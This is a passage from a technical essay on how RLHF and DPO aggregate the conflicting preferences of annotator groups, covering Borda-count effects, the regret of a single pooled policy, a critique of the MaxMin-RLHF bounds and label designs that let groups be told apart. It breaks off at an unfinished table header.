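The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness but lost much of the safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda aggregation. The numbers are consistent with that explanation, but almost any way of averaging the two objectives would give an intermediate result, so the artificial problem is a better test of the theorem.

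### The alternatives that annotators saw change the result

A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with, and therefore on how the developer samples them. Shirali and colleagues show this with two equally large groups and three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. One group's rewards for them are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. The pooled annotators prefer y₂ to y₁, but only 50.2% of the time. Against y₃, y₁ wins 57.5% of the time and y₂ wins 52.0%, so sampling y₃ more often favors y₁ over y₂. If the developer samples y₁ and y₂ equally often, y₂ has the higher fitted reward when y₃ makes up less than about 3.7% of the sampled responses, and y₁ has the higher fitted reward above that share.

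That flip would hardly change a policy trained with β = 1, because the two rewards are nearly tied on either side of it. But the same example with even sampling shows a real loss. Starting from a uniform reference policy, the pooled policy returns y₂ 34% of the time, compared with 51% for the policy that maximises the average reward.

Even with unlimited data, the result depends on how often each pair is sampled when no single reward fits the mixture. If one does fit, as in the summary example, Pukdee and colleagues show that training recovers the pooled choice probabilities exactly for every pair that annotators compared, regardless of how often each pair was sampled. The frequencies can still matter if the model has too little capacity. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO with a restricted policy moves towards the better response,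 away from it or not at all, depending on how often each pair appears, even though the data cover every pair.

A majority's favourite can also lose because of which other alternatives are included. In the main example of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the first choice of three of the five people, so it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red gets the most votes across all pairs, with 7 to blue's 6 and green's 2, because all five people rank red above green. If these five people label many comparisons and always follow their rankings, the fitted rewards are 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue, with green at zero. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

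Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume that the trained model then returns red nearly every time, which requires a weak penalty. With a uniform reference, the model returns red 51% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 0.1.

If green is removed, blue wins, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. In this example, red's Borda count minus blue's is −0.1 + 0.5·D(green), where D(green) is green's share of the sampled responses, so red leads only if that share is above 20%. The language model that writes the candidate responses may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near-duplicates reflects the sampling and filtering process as much as what anyone prefers. If green were a common type of answer that the model could word in a dozen ways, those paraphrases could decide whether red or blue wins.

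Some developers avoid this outcome without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects have several annotators label each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Training then ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), and blue comes first. But the labels no longer show how close each contest was. In the summary example, with enough annotators per pair, medium's 50.3% would appear in the labels as a unanimous preference.

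*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with a related result, a proof that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair. But with one label per pair, every contest looks unanimous, and the only majority visible in the data is the choice of whoever labeled the pair. If that person were picked at random from the five, red would beat blue 40% of the time.

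### A middling response can win

In the summary example, medium has the lowest average reward, at 1 compared with 1.33 for both short and long, but the pooled comparisons rank it first. Groups A and C each choose medium over short 73.1% of the time and group B does so 4.7% of the time, which averages to 50.3%. The rates for medium over long are the same, with A and B swapped. The fitted reward for medium is therefore 0.013 above the other two, and at β = 1 the trained policy produces short, medium and long summaries with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33.

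Shirali and colleagues use this example to show that DPO can promote mediocre responses, and the ranking supports their claim. But the medium summary's lead is so small that the trained policy is almost identical to the uniform reference policy the developer started with. A's strong preference for long summaries and B's equally strong preference for short ones cancel out, so the developer can't use anonymous comparisons to distinguish this population from one with no preference about length.

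| Pooled training data | Policy (short, medium, long) | Drift for A and B | Drift for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.39, 0.22, 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Comparisons | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Compared with demonstrations, comparisons leave the two groups with strong preferences slightly further from their optima and bring the group with mild preferences closer.

Weakening the KL penalty would not help groups A and B. At β = 0.1, A's own optimum is a long summary almost every time, while the pooled policy is (0.32, 0.36, 0.32), so A's drift rises to 0.68. If the developer kept lowering β, the model would eventually give everyone a medium summary.

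### When the Borda order is a reasonable one

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the Borda count and the average reward rank responses identically. Each person's reward for a response differs from the population's average for that response by some amount. If these differences are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, the two rankings agree, except for some unusual distributions that the theorem excludes. The summary example is far from meeting this condition. All three groups give medium a reward of exactly 1, so its differences are all zero, while their rewards for long range from 0 to 4.

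The orders also agree when reward differences are small. Near zero, σ(t) is approximately the straight line ½ + t/4, so the average win rate depends almost entirely on the average reward difference. Halving every reward in the summary example reduces medium's win rate against each alternative from 50.3% to 47.6%, and it drops to last place, where the average reward puts it. Annotators who kept the original rewards but chose less consistently would produce the same figures. If they always picked the summary they liked better, medium would win two thirds of its comparisons. Shirali and colleagues find a similar reversal in their example with two groups, where making people's choices noisier under even sampling moves y₂ back ahead of y₁. How consistently annotators choose can therefore determine which summary the model learns to prefer, even when the annotators' own preferences stay the same.

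Ranking responses by average reward is defensible, but so is ranking them by Borda count, which has a long history as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability. It favours a response that most people prefer to most alternatives over one that some people love and others hate. A developer may want this for an assistant with one default behaviour. The standard criticism is that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

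Borda avoids a response that some group strongly objects to, but only when the objection makes that response lose to many alternatives.

 In the two-response example above, a fifth of the population objected by 10 points and the response still won.

Limiting the weight of strong preferences also has advantages. Under an average-reward rule, one person whose reward for a response is 1,000 can outweigh hundreds of others, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under Borda, each person counts for at most one vote in a comparison. Borda can also be computed from choice frequencies alone, which anonymous comparisons supply, but those comparisons generally aren't enough to determine the average reward.

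Neither argument covers every case, because Borda can go against the majority and the average at the same time. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three options:

- Option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest.
- Option b is worth 3 to 90% of people, including everyone who likes a, and 1 to the rest.
- Option c is worth 2 to everyone.

Option a has the highest average, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But b beats c 90% of the time, which gives b a Borda count of 0.60 against a's 0.57, so pooled training ranks b first.

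Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the three people who like blue best falsely rank red, their second choice, below green. Red's wins fall from 7 to 4, green's rise to 5, and blue comes first with 6. Voting theorists have long known about this weakness, but the developers of a reward model may not realise that they are running a vote. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference-learning objectives implement particular voting rules, most notably Borda, even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

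## What the drift costs each group

Drift measures how far the pooled policy is from a group's optimum, but not how much the group loses as a result. We can measure that loss with the group's own objective F_u, which is its average reward minus the KL penalty. A group's regret under a policy π is F_u(π_u) − F_u(π), the amount it loses by getting π instead of its optimum π_u. Chakraborty and colleagues call this the alignment gap.

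### Regret as a distance

The derivation of the group optimum rewrote the objective as F_u(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_u), where Z does not depend on π. At π = π_u the divergence is zero, which leaves β·log Z. Subtracting gives

F_u(π_u) − F_u(π) = β·KL(π‖π_u).

So regret is β times the KL divergence from the policy the group gets to the policy it wants. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls this a "standard fact", and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives a similar short proof. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a version for sequences of decisions. For a language model, this means the regret for a whole response is β times the sum of the divergences between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the texts that π generates. Even a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to a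 regret of 1 over 1,000 tokens at β = 1.

In the summary example at β = 1, the policy trained on pooled comparisons has a regret of 1.30 units of reward for each of groups A and B, and 0.12 for group C. When one response's reward is 1.30 higher than another's, a person picks the better one 79% of the time.

Group A's loss looks larger if we ignore the KL penalty. Its average reward falls from 3.79 under its own optimum to 1.66 under the pooled policy, a loss of 2.13. Regret is smaller because it subtracts the KL penalty from each policy's reward, and the penalty is 0.82 for A's optimum but almost zero for the pooled policy. Readers of the summaries don't experience the KL penalty, so the loss of reward better measures what they miss. Regret compares the pooled policy with what the developer would have been willing to give group A alone.

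The order of the two policies inside the divergence matters here too. A group loses much more when a policy writes what the group rarely wants than when it leaves out some of what the group likes. Group A loses only 0.07 if the policy always returns a long summary, even though A's optimum sometimes returns the other lengths. It loses 4.07 if the policy always returns a short one.

Drift puts a floor under regret. Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2·TV², gives

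regret ≥ 2β·(drift in total variation)².

Group A's drift of 0.60 therefore guarantees a regret of at least 0.73, against the true 1.30. For group C the floor is 0.115 and the true value is 0.117. There is no matching ceiling in terms of drift alone, because KL divergence can be infinite when total variation is below 1, but there is one in terms of rewards. Suppose that π is the optimal policy for a learned reward r̂ at the same β, and let R be the range of r_u − r̂, meaning its largest value over the responses minus its smallest. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the average of an exponential, then gives

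regret ≤ R²/(8β),

and regret also never exceeds R. For group A, R is 4 and the ceiling is 2. For group C, R is 0.99 and the ceiling is 0.12.

### What any single policy must cost

Suppose that the developer can deploy only one policy and wants to keep the average regret low. (Averaging assumes that a point of reward matters equally in every group.) Since the shares w_u add up to 1,

Σ_u w_u·β·KL(π‖π_u) = β·Σ_y π(y)·log( π(y) / Π_u π_u(y)^(w_u) ).

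The product Π_u π_u(y)^(w_u) is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that the group optima give to response y. These geometric means generally add up to less than 1, so they are not yet a policy. Let G be their sum over all responses, and let π_avg(y) = Π_u π_u(y)^(w_u)/G. Substituting this in gives

average regret = −β·log G + β·KL(π‖π_avg).

The term −β·log G does not depend on π and is the smallest average regret that any single policy can reach. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so G is at most 1 and this minimum is never negative. It is zero only if all the groups have the same optimum, and it grows as their optima overlap less. The term β·KL(π‖π_avg) is the average regret that aggregation adds when the developer deploys a policy other than π_avg.

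To see which policy π_avg is, write each group optimum as π_ref(y)·exp(r_u(y)/β)/Z_u and take the weighted geometric mean. The reference policy comes out unchanged, the exponents average, and the constants Z_u disappear in the rescaling:

π_avg(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( Σ_u w_u·r_u(y)/β ).

This is the average-reward policy, which Shirali and colleagues propose as the target when one policy must serve several groups. Maximising the average reward under the KL penalty therefore gives the same policy as minimising the average regret.

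The mathematics is much older than language models. Statisticians call the normalised geometric mean a logarithmic opinion pool and use it to combine forecasts. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a review of ways to combine probability models, includes the theorem that this pool minimises the average divergence used here. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) covers both orders of the divergence. The best compromise is the geometric mean when the candidate policy comes first, as in regret, and the arithmetic mixture when the groups' distributions come first, as in the loss on pooled demonstrations.

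*Information from coincidences* (2026) notes that the geometric mean is the only way of pooling that commutes with Bayesian updating. In preference training, a developer can therefore add the same safety bonus to every group's reward before or after combining the groups and get the same policy, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mixture. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that splitting one member of the pool into identical copies, and dividing its weight among them, doesn't change the result. The costs above therefore don't depend on whether the developer records like-minded people as one group or as five with the same total weight.

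The following table shows the regrets in the summary example at β = 1.

| Policy | Short, medium, long | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-reward policy | 0.37, 0.26, 0.37 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0.895 |
| Pooled demonstrations | 0.39, 0.22, 0.39 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 0.899 |
| Reference policy, no training | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.12 | 0.907 |
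| Pooled comparisons | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.12 | 0.908 |
| Always long | 0, 0, 1 | 0.07 | 4.07 | 1.55 | 1.894 |

Of the 0.908 average regret for pooled comparisons, 0.895 comes from using a single policy and 0.013 is the aggregation cost. Training on pooled comparisons leaves this population very slightly worse off than no preference training, because it moves the policy towards medium summaries when the average reward favours the other two. Even a perfect method of combining the groups' preferences would remove only the aggregation cost, which is 1.4% of the average regret. The developer can remove more only by letting the model respond differently to different groups.

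The proportions are less lopsided in the earlier example, where 80% of people prefer response a by 1 and 20% prefer b by 10. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, pooled comparisons lead to an average regret of 1.07, of which 0.79 comes from using a single policy and 0.29 is the aggregation cost (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The majority's regret is only 0.05, while the minority's is 5.17. Switching to the average-reward policy would lower the average regret to 0.79, cutting the minority's to 1.77 but raising the majority's to 0.54.

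A developer cannot determine this regret from the training loss. When people write demonstrations, disagreement between the groups can add at most −Σ_u w_u·log w_u to the loss, which is 1.10 for three equal groups, but regret has no such limit. If every reward in the summary example were ten times larger, the regret from using a single policy would rise from 0.90 to about 16, while the amount disagreement adds to the loss would rise only from 0.56 to 1.10.

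### The effect of the KL strength

Lowering β helps a group that has its own model, but when groups share a model, it also widens the gap between what each group gets and what it would get from its own.

| β | Medium summaries, pooled comparisons | Medium summaries, average-reward policy | Cost of a single policy | Aggregation cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 32% | 0.259 | 0.003 | 0.262 |
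| 1 | 34% | 26% | 0.895 | 0.013 | 0.908 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 2% | 1.596 | 0.082 | 1.678 |
| 0.01 | 64% | 0% | 1.660 | 0.212 | 1.871 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.667 | 0.333 | 2.000 |

In the last row, the penalty vanishes, so regret depends only on rewards. Everyone gets a medium summary, worth 1 to each group. Groups A and B each lose 3 because they could have had a reward of 4, while C loses nothing, so the average regret is 2. Separate models would give the three groups an average reward of 3, but no single policy can average more than 4/3, so 1.67 of the regret is unavoidable with a single policy. The other 0.33 is the difference between 4/3 and the medium summary's reward of 1.

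Group A's average reward from the pooled policy is nearly the same at β = 4 (about 1.67) as at β = 1 (about 1.66). Its regret is lower at β = 4 because a strong penalty would also have kept a model trained for A alone close to the reference. So regret is not a fair way to compare how satisfied people are at different values of β, and low regret at β = 4 doesn't mean that the groups are well served.

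The aggregation cost rises from almost nothing to a sixth of the total, although the fitted rewards are the same in every row. Medium's fitted reward is only 0.013 higher than the other two, but the optimal policy divides reward differences by β before exponentiating them. This difference multiplies medium's odds over each alternative by 1.01 at β = 1, by 3.6 at β = 0.01 and by more than 300,000 at β = 0.001. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large once a developer optimises a policy against it.

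*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) gives a bound that applies to any number of responses. If every response in a set has a reward at least Δ below the highest reward, the policy's total probability for the set is at most exp(−Δ/β) times the ratio of the set's reference probability to that of the top responses. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) For any positive Δ, the set's probability approaches zero as β does. In the summary example, the short and long summaries together fall below 1% of responses once β is under about 0.0024.

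With only two responses, the same mechanism exaggerates majorities. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·p(y)^(1/β), where p(y) is the fraction of people who choose y. If 60% choose one response and the reference is uniform, the policy returns it 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. In the paper's example of two synonyms, a population with no strong preference between them would still get one of the words nearly every time.

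A very small β also amplifies sampling error. With 10,000 comparisons between medium and short summaries, the standard error of the choice rate is 0.5 percentage points, which is larger than medium's 0.3-point lead over an even split. A developer with that much data and a very small β could end up with a model that gives everyone the same summary length, and it could be any of the three.

### A lower bound from choice rates

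A developer who knows only how often each group picks each response can still show that the fitted reward must be wrong for some of them. With two groups and one comparison, the argument takes three steps. Let d_u be group u's reward difference between the two responses and p_u = σ(d_u) the rate at which its members choose the first response. The pooled rate P is the weighted average of p_A and p_B, so

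|P − p_u| = (1 − w_u)·|p_A − p_B|.

The fitted reward difference d̂ satisfies σ(d̂) = P. And the logistic curve is never steeper than ¼, so a gap between two choice rates requires a gap at least four times as large between the rewards behind them:

|d̂ − d_u| ≥ 4·(1 − w_u)·|p_A − p_B|.

The lower bound on a group's error is larger when the group is smaller and when the groups' choices differ more. In the 80–20 example, it is 0.58 for the majority, whose true error is 0.66, and 2.34 for the minority, whose true error is 10.34. The bound is loose for the minority because once preferences are strong, strengthening them further barely changes choice rates. The bound cannot exceed 4 because |p_A − p_B| cannot exceed 1.

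At β = 1 with a uniform reference and two responses, a policy returns each response exactly as often as its reward function predicts people will choose it. The drift is then |P − p_u|, and Pinsker's inequality turns the same argument into a bound on regret:

regret ≥ 2·(1 − w_u)²·(p_A − p_B)².

This gives 0.043 for the majority and 0.68 for the minority, compared with true regrets of 0.050 and 5.17.

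### The general bounds in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues aim to prove similar bounds for any number of groups and responses. They assume that rewards are linear, r_u(y) = ⟨φ_u, ψ(y)⟩, where ψ(y) is a list of numerical features of the response, no longer than D as a vector, and φ_u contains the weights that group u puts on those features. Let φ* be the weights fitted to the pooled comparisons. Lemma 1 in the current version then gives

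‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε·(1 − w_u)/(4D).

Here ε is the total variation distance between the choice probabilities of group u and some group j, minus the largest such distance between j and any group other than u.

Theorem 1 carries the mismatch over to the alignment gap. Its original form was

alignment gap ≥ (λ_ψ·L_π/(16β²D²))·Σ_k w_k·TV(p_u, p_k),

where p_k stands for group k's choice probabilities and λ_ψ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix ΨᵀΨ built from the features, which is near zero if some combination of weights hardly affects the rewards. L_π limits how fast the logarithm of a probability can change with the probability itself. It equals 1/c if the policies give every response a probability of at least c. The current version has ε·(1 − w_u) in place of the sum, again to the first power.

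The original bounds are false. Their proof equated a group's distance from the pooled choice probabilities with the average of its distances from the separate groups, but differences in opposite directions can cancel. If the running example is limited to short and long summaries, group C is indifferent between them, and so is the pooled population, because A and B balance each other. Pooled training therefore gives C exactly its optimum, with no reward mismatch and no regret. But the weighted sum for C is 0.32, so the original lemma and theorem both imply that C loses something. Chakraborty and colleagues have acknowledged a bug in an earlier proof, and the revised lemma avoids this case, since ε is negative for group C.

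The revised lemma still has two weaknesses. Its proof assumes that a single reward reproduces the averaged preferences, which pooled Bradley–Terry data generally don't allow. Also, ε is positive only for a group that is strictly farther from some group j than every other group is. When the choice is between medium and short, groups A and C both pick medium 73% of the time, so neither is farther from B than the other. The lemma then proves nothing about either of them, although the pooled rate is only 50%. Recording one distinctive group as two identical ones would likewise reduce ε to zero for both. (Chakraborty and colleagues call the most distant group the minority, but its distance has nothing to do with its size.)

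Both weaknesses are repairable. Under the assumptions of the Borda theorem, the fitted model gets every response's overall win rate right even when no single reward fits the data. Let B_u(y) be the Borda count of y among the members of group u alone, and B₋u(y) its count among everyone else. The predicted win rate then differs from the group's own by (1 − w_u)·|B₋u(y) − B_u(y)|. At least one alternative z must account for a gap of that size or more, so the fitted reward difference between y and z is wrong for group u by at least

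4·(1 − w_u)·|B₋u(y) − B_u(y)|.

For group A and the long summary, this comes to 1.25, and the largest true error is 4. The result doesn't require linear rewards or a group that is farthest from another.

Theorem 1 is harder to save. Its proof has four errors in a row:

- It takes the curvature of the objective to be 1, when the KL penalty makes it β.
- It divides by L_π where the argument requires L_π squared. If the rarest response has a probability of 0.01, this inflates the bound a hundredfold.
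- It drops the constants Z when converting policies into rewards. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would then raise the bound, although neither the policies nor the regret would change.
- It uses the lemma's bound squared, while the theorem has the first power.

A lower bound on regret proportional to the disagreement between groups cannot hold with any fixed positive constant, because regret shrinks with the square of the disagreement and falls below the bound when the groups are close enough. For two equal groups with reward differences of +δ and −δ between two responses, β = 1 and a uniform reference, the pooled policy is 50/50. Each group's regret is then about δ²/8, while ε·(1 − w_u) is about δ/4. At δ = 0.1, regret is about 0.00125 and ε·(1 − w_u) is about 0.025. At δ = 0.01, they are about 0.0000125 and 0.0025.

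Correcting all four errors does give a valid bound. If we shift r_u and r̂ so that each averages zero over the responses, then

regret ≥ (c²/(2β))·‖r_u − r̂‖².

But c is the smallest probability that either policy assigns to any response, and the bound is tiny because it depends on c². For group A at β = 1, it guarantees only that regret is at least 0.001, while the true regret is 1.30 and the floor from drift is 0.73. For a model that writes whole paragraphs, c would be too small for the bound to be useful.

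The paper's qualitative claim still holds, which is that pooled training fits a group worse when the group supplies less of the data and differs more from everyone else. But almost all of the regret in the summary example comes from having a single policy, although Chakraborty and colleagues present the alignment gap as an impossibility result for training with a single reward. Their method also produces one policy for everyone, so its average regret in that example could not be below 0.895 either.

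## What labels must record for groups to be told apart

Training the average-reward policy requires knowing how the responses compare in average reward. Ordinary preference labels do not contain this information, no matter how many are collected. Recording more with each label can supply some of it, but some ways of doing so cost much more than others.

### Anonymous comparisons

An anonymous comparison does not record who made it or which group they belong to. Even with unlimited data, the developer learns only the pooled rate P at which people prefer one response to the other in each pair. Pukdee and colleagues treat these rates as all the information that comparison data contain, however people choose.

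Different populations can produce the same win rate. In the earlier example, 80% of people prefer response a by 1, 20% prefer b by 10, and a wins 58.5% of comparisons. Response a would also win 58.5% of comparisons in a second population where everyone prefers it by 0.34. But b's average reward is higher by 1.2 in the first population, while a's is higher by 0.34 in the second. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the average-reward policy would return b 77% of the time for the first population and 42% for the second. The developer can't tell from the comparisons which of these policies to train.

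Shirali and colleagues generalise this in their Proposition 5.1. If there are at least two responses and two groups, and choice probabilities vary continuously with reward differences, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons more reliably than by guessing. This holds even if the number of comparisons depends on the average rewards, as long as it doesn't depend on how the groups differ. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by 100, and add enough indifferent people to make up 99% of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but almost all the labels become coin flips. With larger multipliers and correspondingly more indifferent people, the data approach coin flips whatever the original ranking was. An algorithm that beat guessing for every possible ranking would therefore have to beat guessing on coin flips, which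 is impossible. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved a version for people who always choose the response they value more.

The variance of the reward difference across groups would at least measure how much the groups disagree. It is 19.4 in the first population above and zero in the second, so anonymous comparisons cannot reveal it either. Proposition 5.2 proves this for M-estimators, methods that minimise a loss summed over data points, which include nearly all training methods in use. Each label enters the loss as a single yes or no, so with unlimited data the loss depends on the groups only through P.

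Comparisons among three or more responses sometimes reveal that people have different rewards, because pooled choices fail the loop test only when rewards differ. But the choices in the summary example pass the test even though people disagree, so passing is not evidence that they agree.

### Two labels from the same person

Suppose that each annotator labels the same pair twice, and that the second answer does not depend on the first except through the person's preferences. Let p_u be the rate at which group u chooses y₂. The probability that a random person chooses y₂ both times is J₁ = Σ_u w_u·p_u², and the probability that they choose y₂ and then y₁ is J₂ = Σ_u w_u·p_u(1 − p_u). These add up to P, so the variance of the choice rates across groups is

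v = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

In the summary example, two random people agree about short and long summaries 50% of the time, while one person asked twice gives the same answer 81% of the time. That makes v about 0.155. If nobody cared about length, both figures would be 50% and v would be zero. A second label from each person therefore distinguishes these two populations, which look identical in anonymous data. With 100 people, the standard error of the 81% figure would be about 4 percentage points, so a developer could detect the difference using a small subset of the data.

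Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that forcing people to choose between responses hides when they have no preference. An even split could come from people who each choose inconsistently, two groups with firm, opposing preferences, people with no preference, or any mix of the three. Separating them requires both repeated labels, which measure firm disagreement, and a "no preference" option, which measures lack of preference. For one pair of responses, with both quantities 0.2 away from the developer's thresholds, the paper's worst-case guarantee at 95% confidence requires about 3,800 repeated pairs, 15,300 anonymous labels and 240 labels with the extra option. In the paper's simulations, 512 anonymous labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough for reliable results, though the simulated annotators followed the paper's model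 exactly.

Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes inconsistent choices look like firm disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that answers also depend on framing, wording and the order of the responses. Someone who always picks the response on the left would seem to have a stable preference if the responses appeared in the same order both times, so the developer should randomise the order.

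Shirali and colleagues avoid asking the same question twice. They train a network on two different comparisons by the same person to predict the probability of a joint outcome, and then give it the same comparison in both places to obtain J₁ and J₂. Their Lemma 5.3 converts the variance of choice rates into an approximate variance of reward differences:

V ≈ v/σ′(Δr̄)²,

where Δr̄ is the average reward difference and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The approximation is poor when preferences are strong. For short against long summaries it gives 2.5, and the true variance is 10.7, because choice rates of 98% and 2% can hardly become more extreme.

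The variance corrects DPO as follows. Let h be the reward difference between y₂ and y₁ that the policy implies through the DPO formula. Standard DPO predicts that people choose y₂ at the rate σ(h), which would be right for the average-reward policy only if everyone had the same rewards. A Taylor expansion around the average adds the first correction for disagreement:

P ≈ σ(h) + ½·σ″(h)·V.

For medium against short summaries, the average reward difference is −1/3. From this, the uncorrected formula gives a rate of 41.7%, and the corrected formula, using the true variance, gives 48.9%. The actual rate is 50.3%.

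Training must use the formula in reverse, to infer the reward difference from the rate, and here the correction can fail. Since σ″(0) = 0, the formula still predicts 50% when the two rewards are equal, so medium's 50.3% still implies a small lead. Starting from the reference policy and using the variance from Lemma 5.3, the corrected fit puts medium 0.022 ahead. Standard DPO puts it 0.013 ahead, but it should be 0.33 behind. Medium falls behind only if the developer multiplies the correction by more than about 2.4.

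Shirali and colleagues had better results in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three groups of equal size. Standard DPO favoured responses midway between the groups' favourites. The corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average reward, and multipliers above 1 moved it further.

### A label from every group on every pair

If K equally large groups each label every pair once, a developer can recover the average-reward policy exactly from the pairs on which all groups agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that group u chooses y₂ over y₁ are exp(Δr_u), where Δr_u is the group's reward for y₂ minus its reward for y₁. Among the unanimous pairs, the odds that the groups chose y₂ are the product of each group's odds, exp(Σ_u Δr_u), so y₂ wins with probability σ(K·Δr̄), where Δr̄ is the average of Δr_u across groups.

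Proposition 6.1 turns this into a training loss. The developer keeps only the unanimous pairs and trains with −log σ(K·h), where h is the winner's implied reward minus the loser's. With unlimited data, the policy that minimises this loss is the average-reward policy.

When the three groups compare medium and short summaries, they unanimously choose medium 2.5% of the time and short 6.9% of the time. Short wins 73% of the unanimous votes, which gives 3h = −1 and the correct difference of −1/3. The other 91% of votes are not unanimous and can't be used, so each usable comparison takes about 32 labels. Comparing short with long takes about 170, because A and B almost always disagree. Ten groups that were all indifferent would need 5,120 labels per usable comparison.

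Theorem 6.2 shows that no better loss of this kind exists for more than three groups. Suppose that the groups are equally large, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through π and π_ref. Then any loss that leads to the average-reward policy with unlimited data must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. If a split vote affected the gradient, its effect would have to cancel out at the average-reward policy for every possible combination of the groups' choice rates. With four or more groups, this is possible only if the effect is zero. The theorem doesn't cover the three groups in the summary example.

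Shirali and colleagues tested the loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The policy's ranking agreed with the average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous labels. For separately trained reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. But they built the training set by sampling votes for each pair until the groups agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the labels a developer would have to discard.

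Avoiding the theorem requires giving up direct training. A developer who knows each annotator's group can instead fit a separate reward model to each group's labels, average the rewards, relabel the comparisons with the average, and run ordinary DPO on the result. This uses every label, and the groups do not have to label the same pairs, but it requires training and storing K reward models. Like every method here that recovers average rewards from choices, it also infers the strength of a group's preferences from how consistently its members choose, so a group that labelled carelessly would seem to care less and would have less influence on the policy.

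### Annotator identifiers without group labels

Often a developer knows which labels came from the same person but not which group the person belongs to. Recording country or age doesn't necessarily help, because people of the same age can want different things. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, infer the groups from the labels with a method called EM-DPO. It adapts expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting models with hidden categories:

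1. The developer chooses a number of groups K and starts with K copies of the reference policy and equal estimated shares η_k.
2. For each annotator i, the algorithm multiplies together the probabilities that policy k gives to all of that person's choices, then multiplies by η_k. Rescaling over the K policies gives γ_ik, the estimated probability that person i belongs to group k.
3. The new share η_k is the average of γ_ik over all annotators.
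4. Each policy trains by DPO on everyone's labels, with person i's labels weighted by γ_ik.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds.

If the policies started as exact copies, step 2 would give every annotator equal weights and the policies would stay identical. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin with a rough clustering of the annotators, and warn that the result is sensitive to this choice. They also assume that the prompts people label don't depend on their group, which may not hold when users write their own prompts.

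A few labels from the same annotator can show which group that person probably belongs to. If the three policies already match groups A, B and C in the summary example, an annotator who chooses long over short once has a 65% chance of belonging to A and a 33% chance of belonging to C. After three such choices on similar prompts, the chance of A is 88%, and after five it is 97%.

Finding the right policies is harder. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that it is impossible if each person gives only one binary comparison, even with infinitely many people. They assume that rewards are linear in known features of the response, and consider a population in which half the people weight the features by φ and the other half by −φ. Every pooled choice rate is then exactly 50%, whatever φ is, and recording an identifier for each person does not help because each identifier appears only once.

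In the abstract, they claim more broadly that binary comparisons are insufficient whenever each person gives a finite number of them. The proof covers only one comparison per person, and its example fails with two, because how often people give the same answer twice depends on φ. By a standard result on mixtures of binomial distributions, 2K − 1 independent answers per person to the same question are enough to recover K groups' shares and choice rates on it, so five answers are enough for three groups. Recovering a person's full reward function takes far more, since the comparisons must vary in as many independent ways as there are features.

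An easier improvement is to ask each person to choose the best of three responses. Chidambaram and colleagues restate an econometrics theorem by Fox and others that one such choice from each of an unlimited number of people is enough to determine the whole distribution of feature weights in the population. The theorem requires enough variety in the features, weights that are independent of the responses shown, and a distribution of weights without very heavy tails.

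The summary example shows why a third option helps. If people chose one of the three lengths, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward), the pooled rates would be 39% short, 22% medium and 39% long. Under a single reward function that produced these rates, medium would beat short in only 36% of binary comparisons, but it actually wins 50.3%. People must therefore have different rewards, although the binary comparisons alone fit a single reward perfectly.

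Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one label per person. They scored each personality on the trained model that suited it best.

| Training method | Accuracy, first personality | Second | Third |
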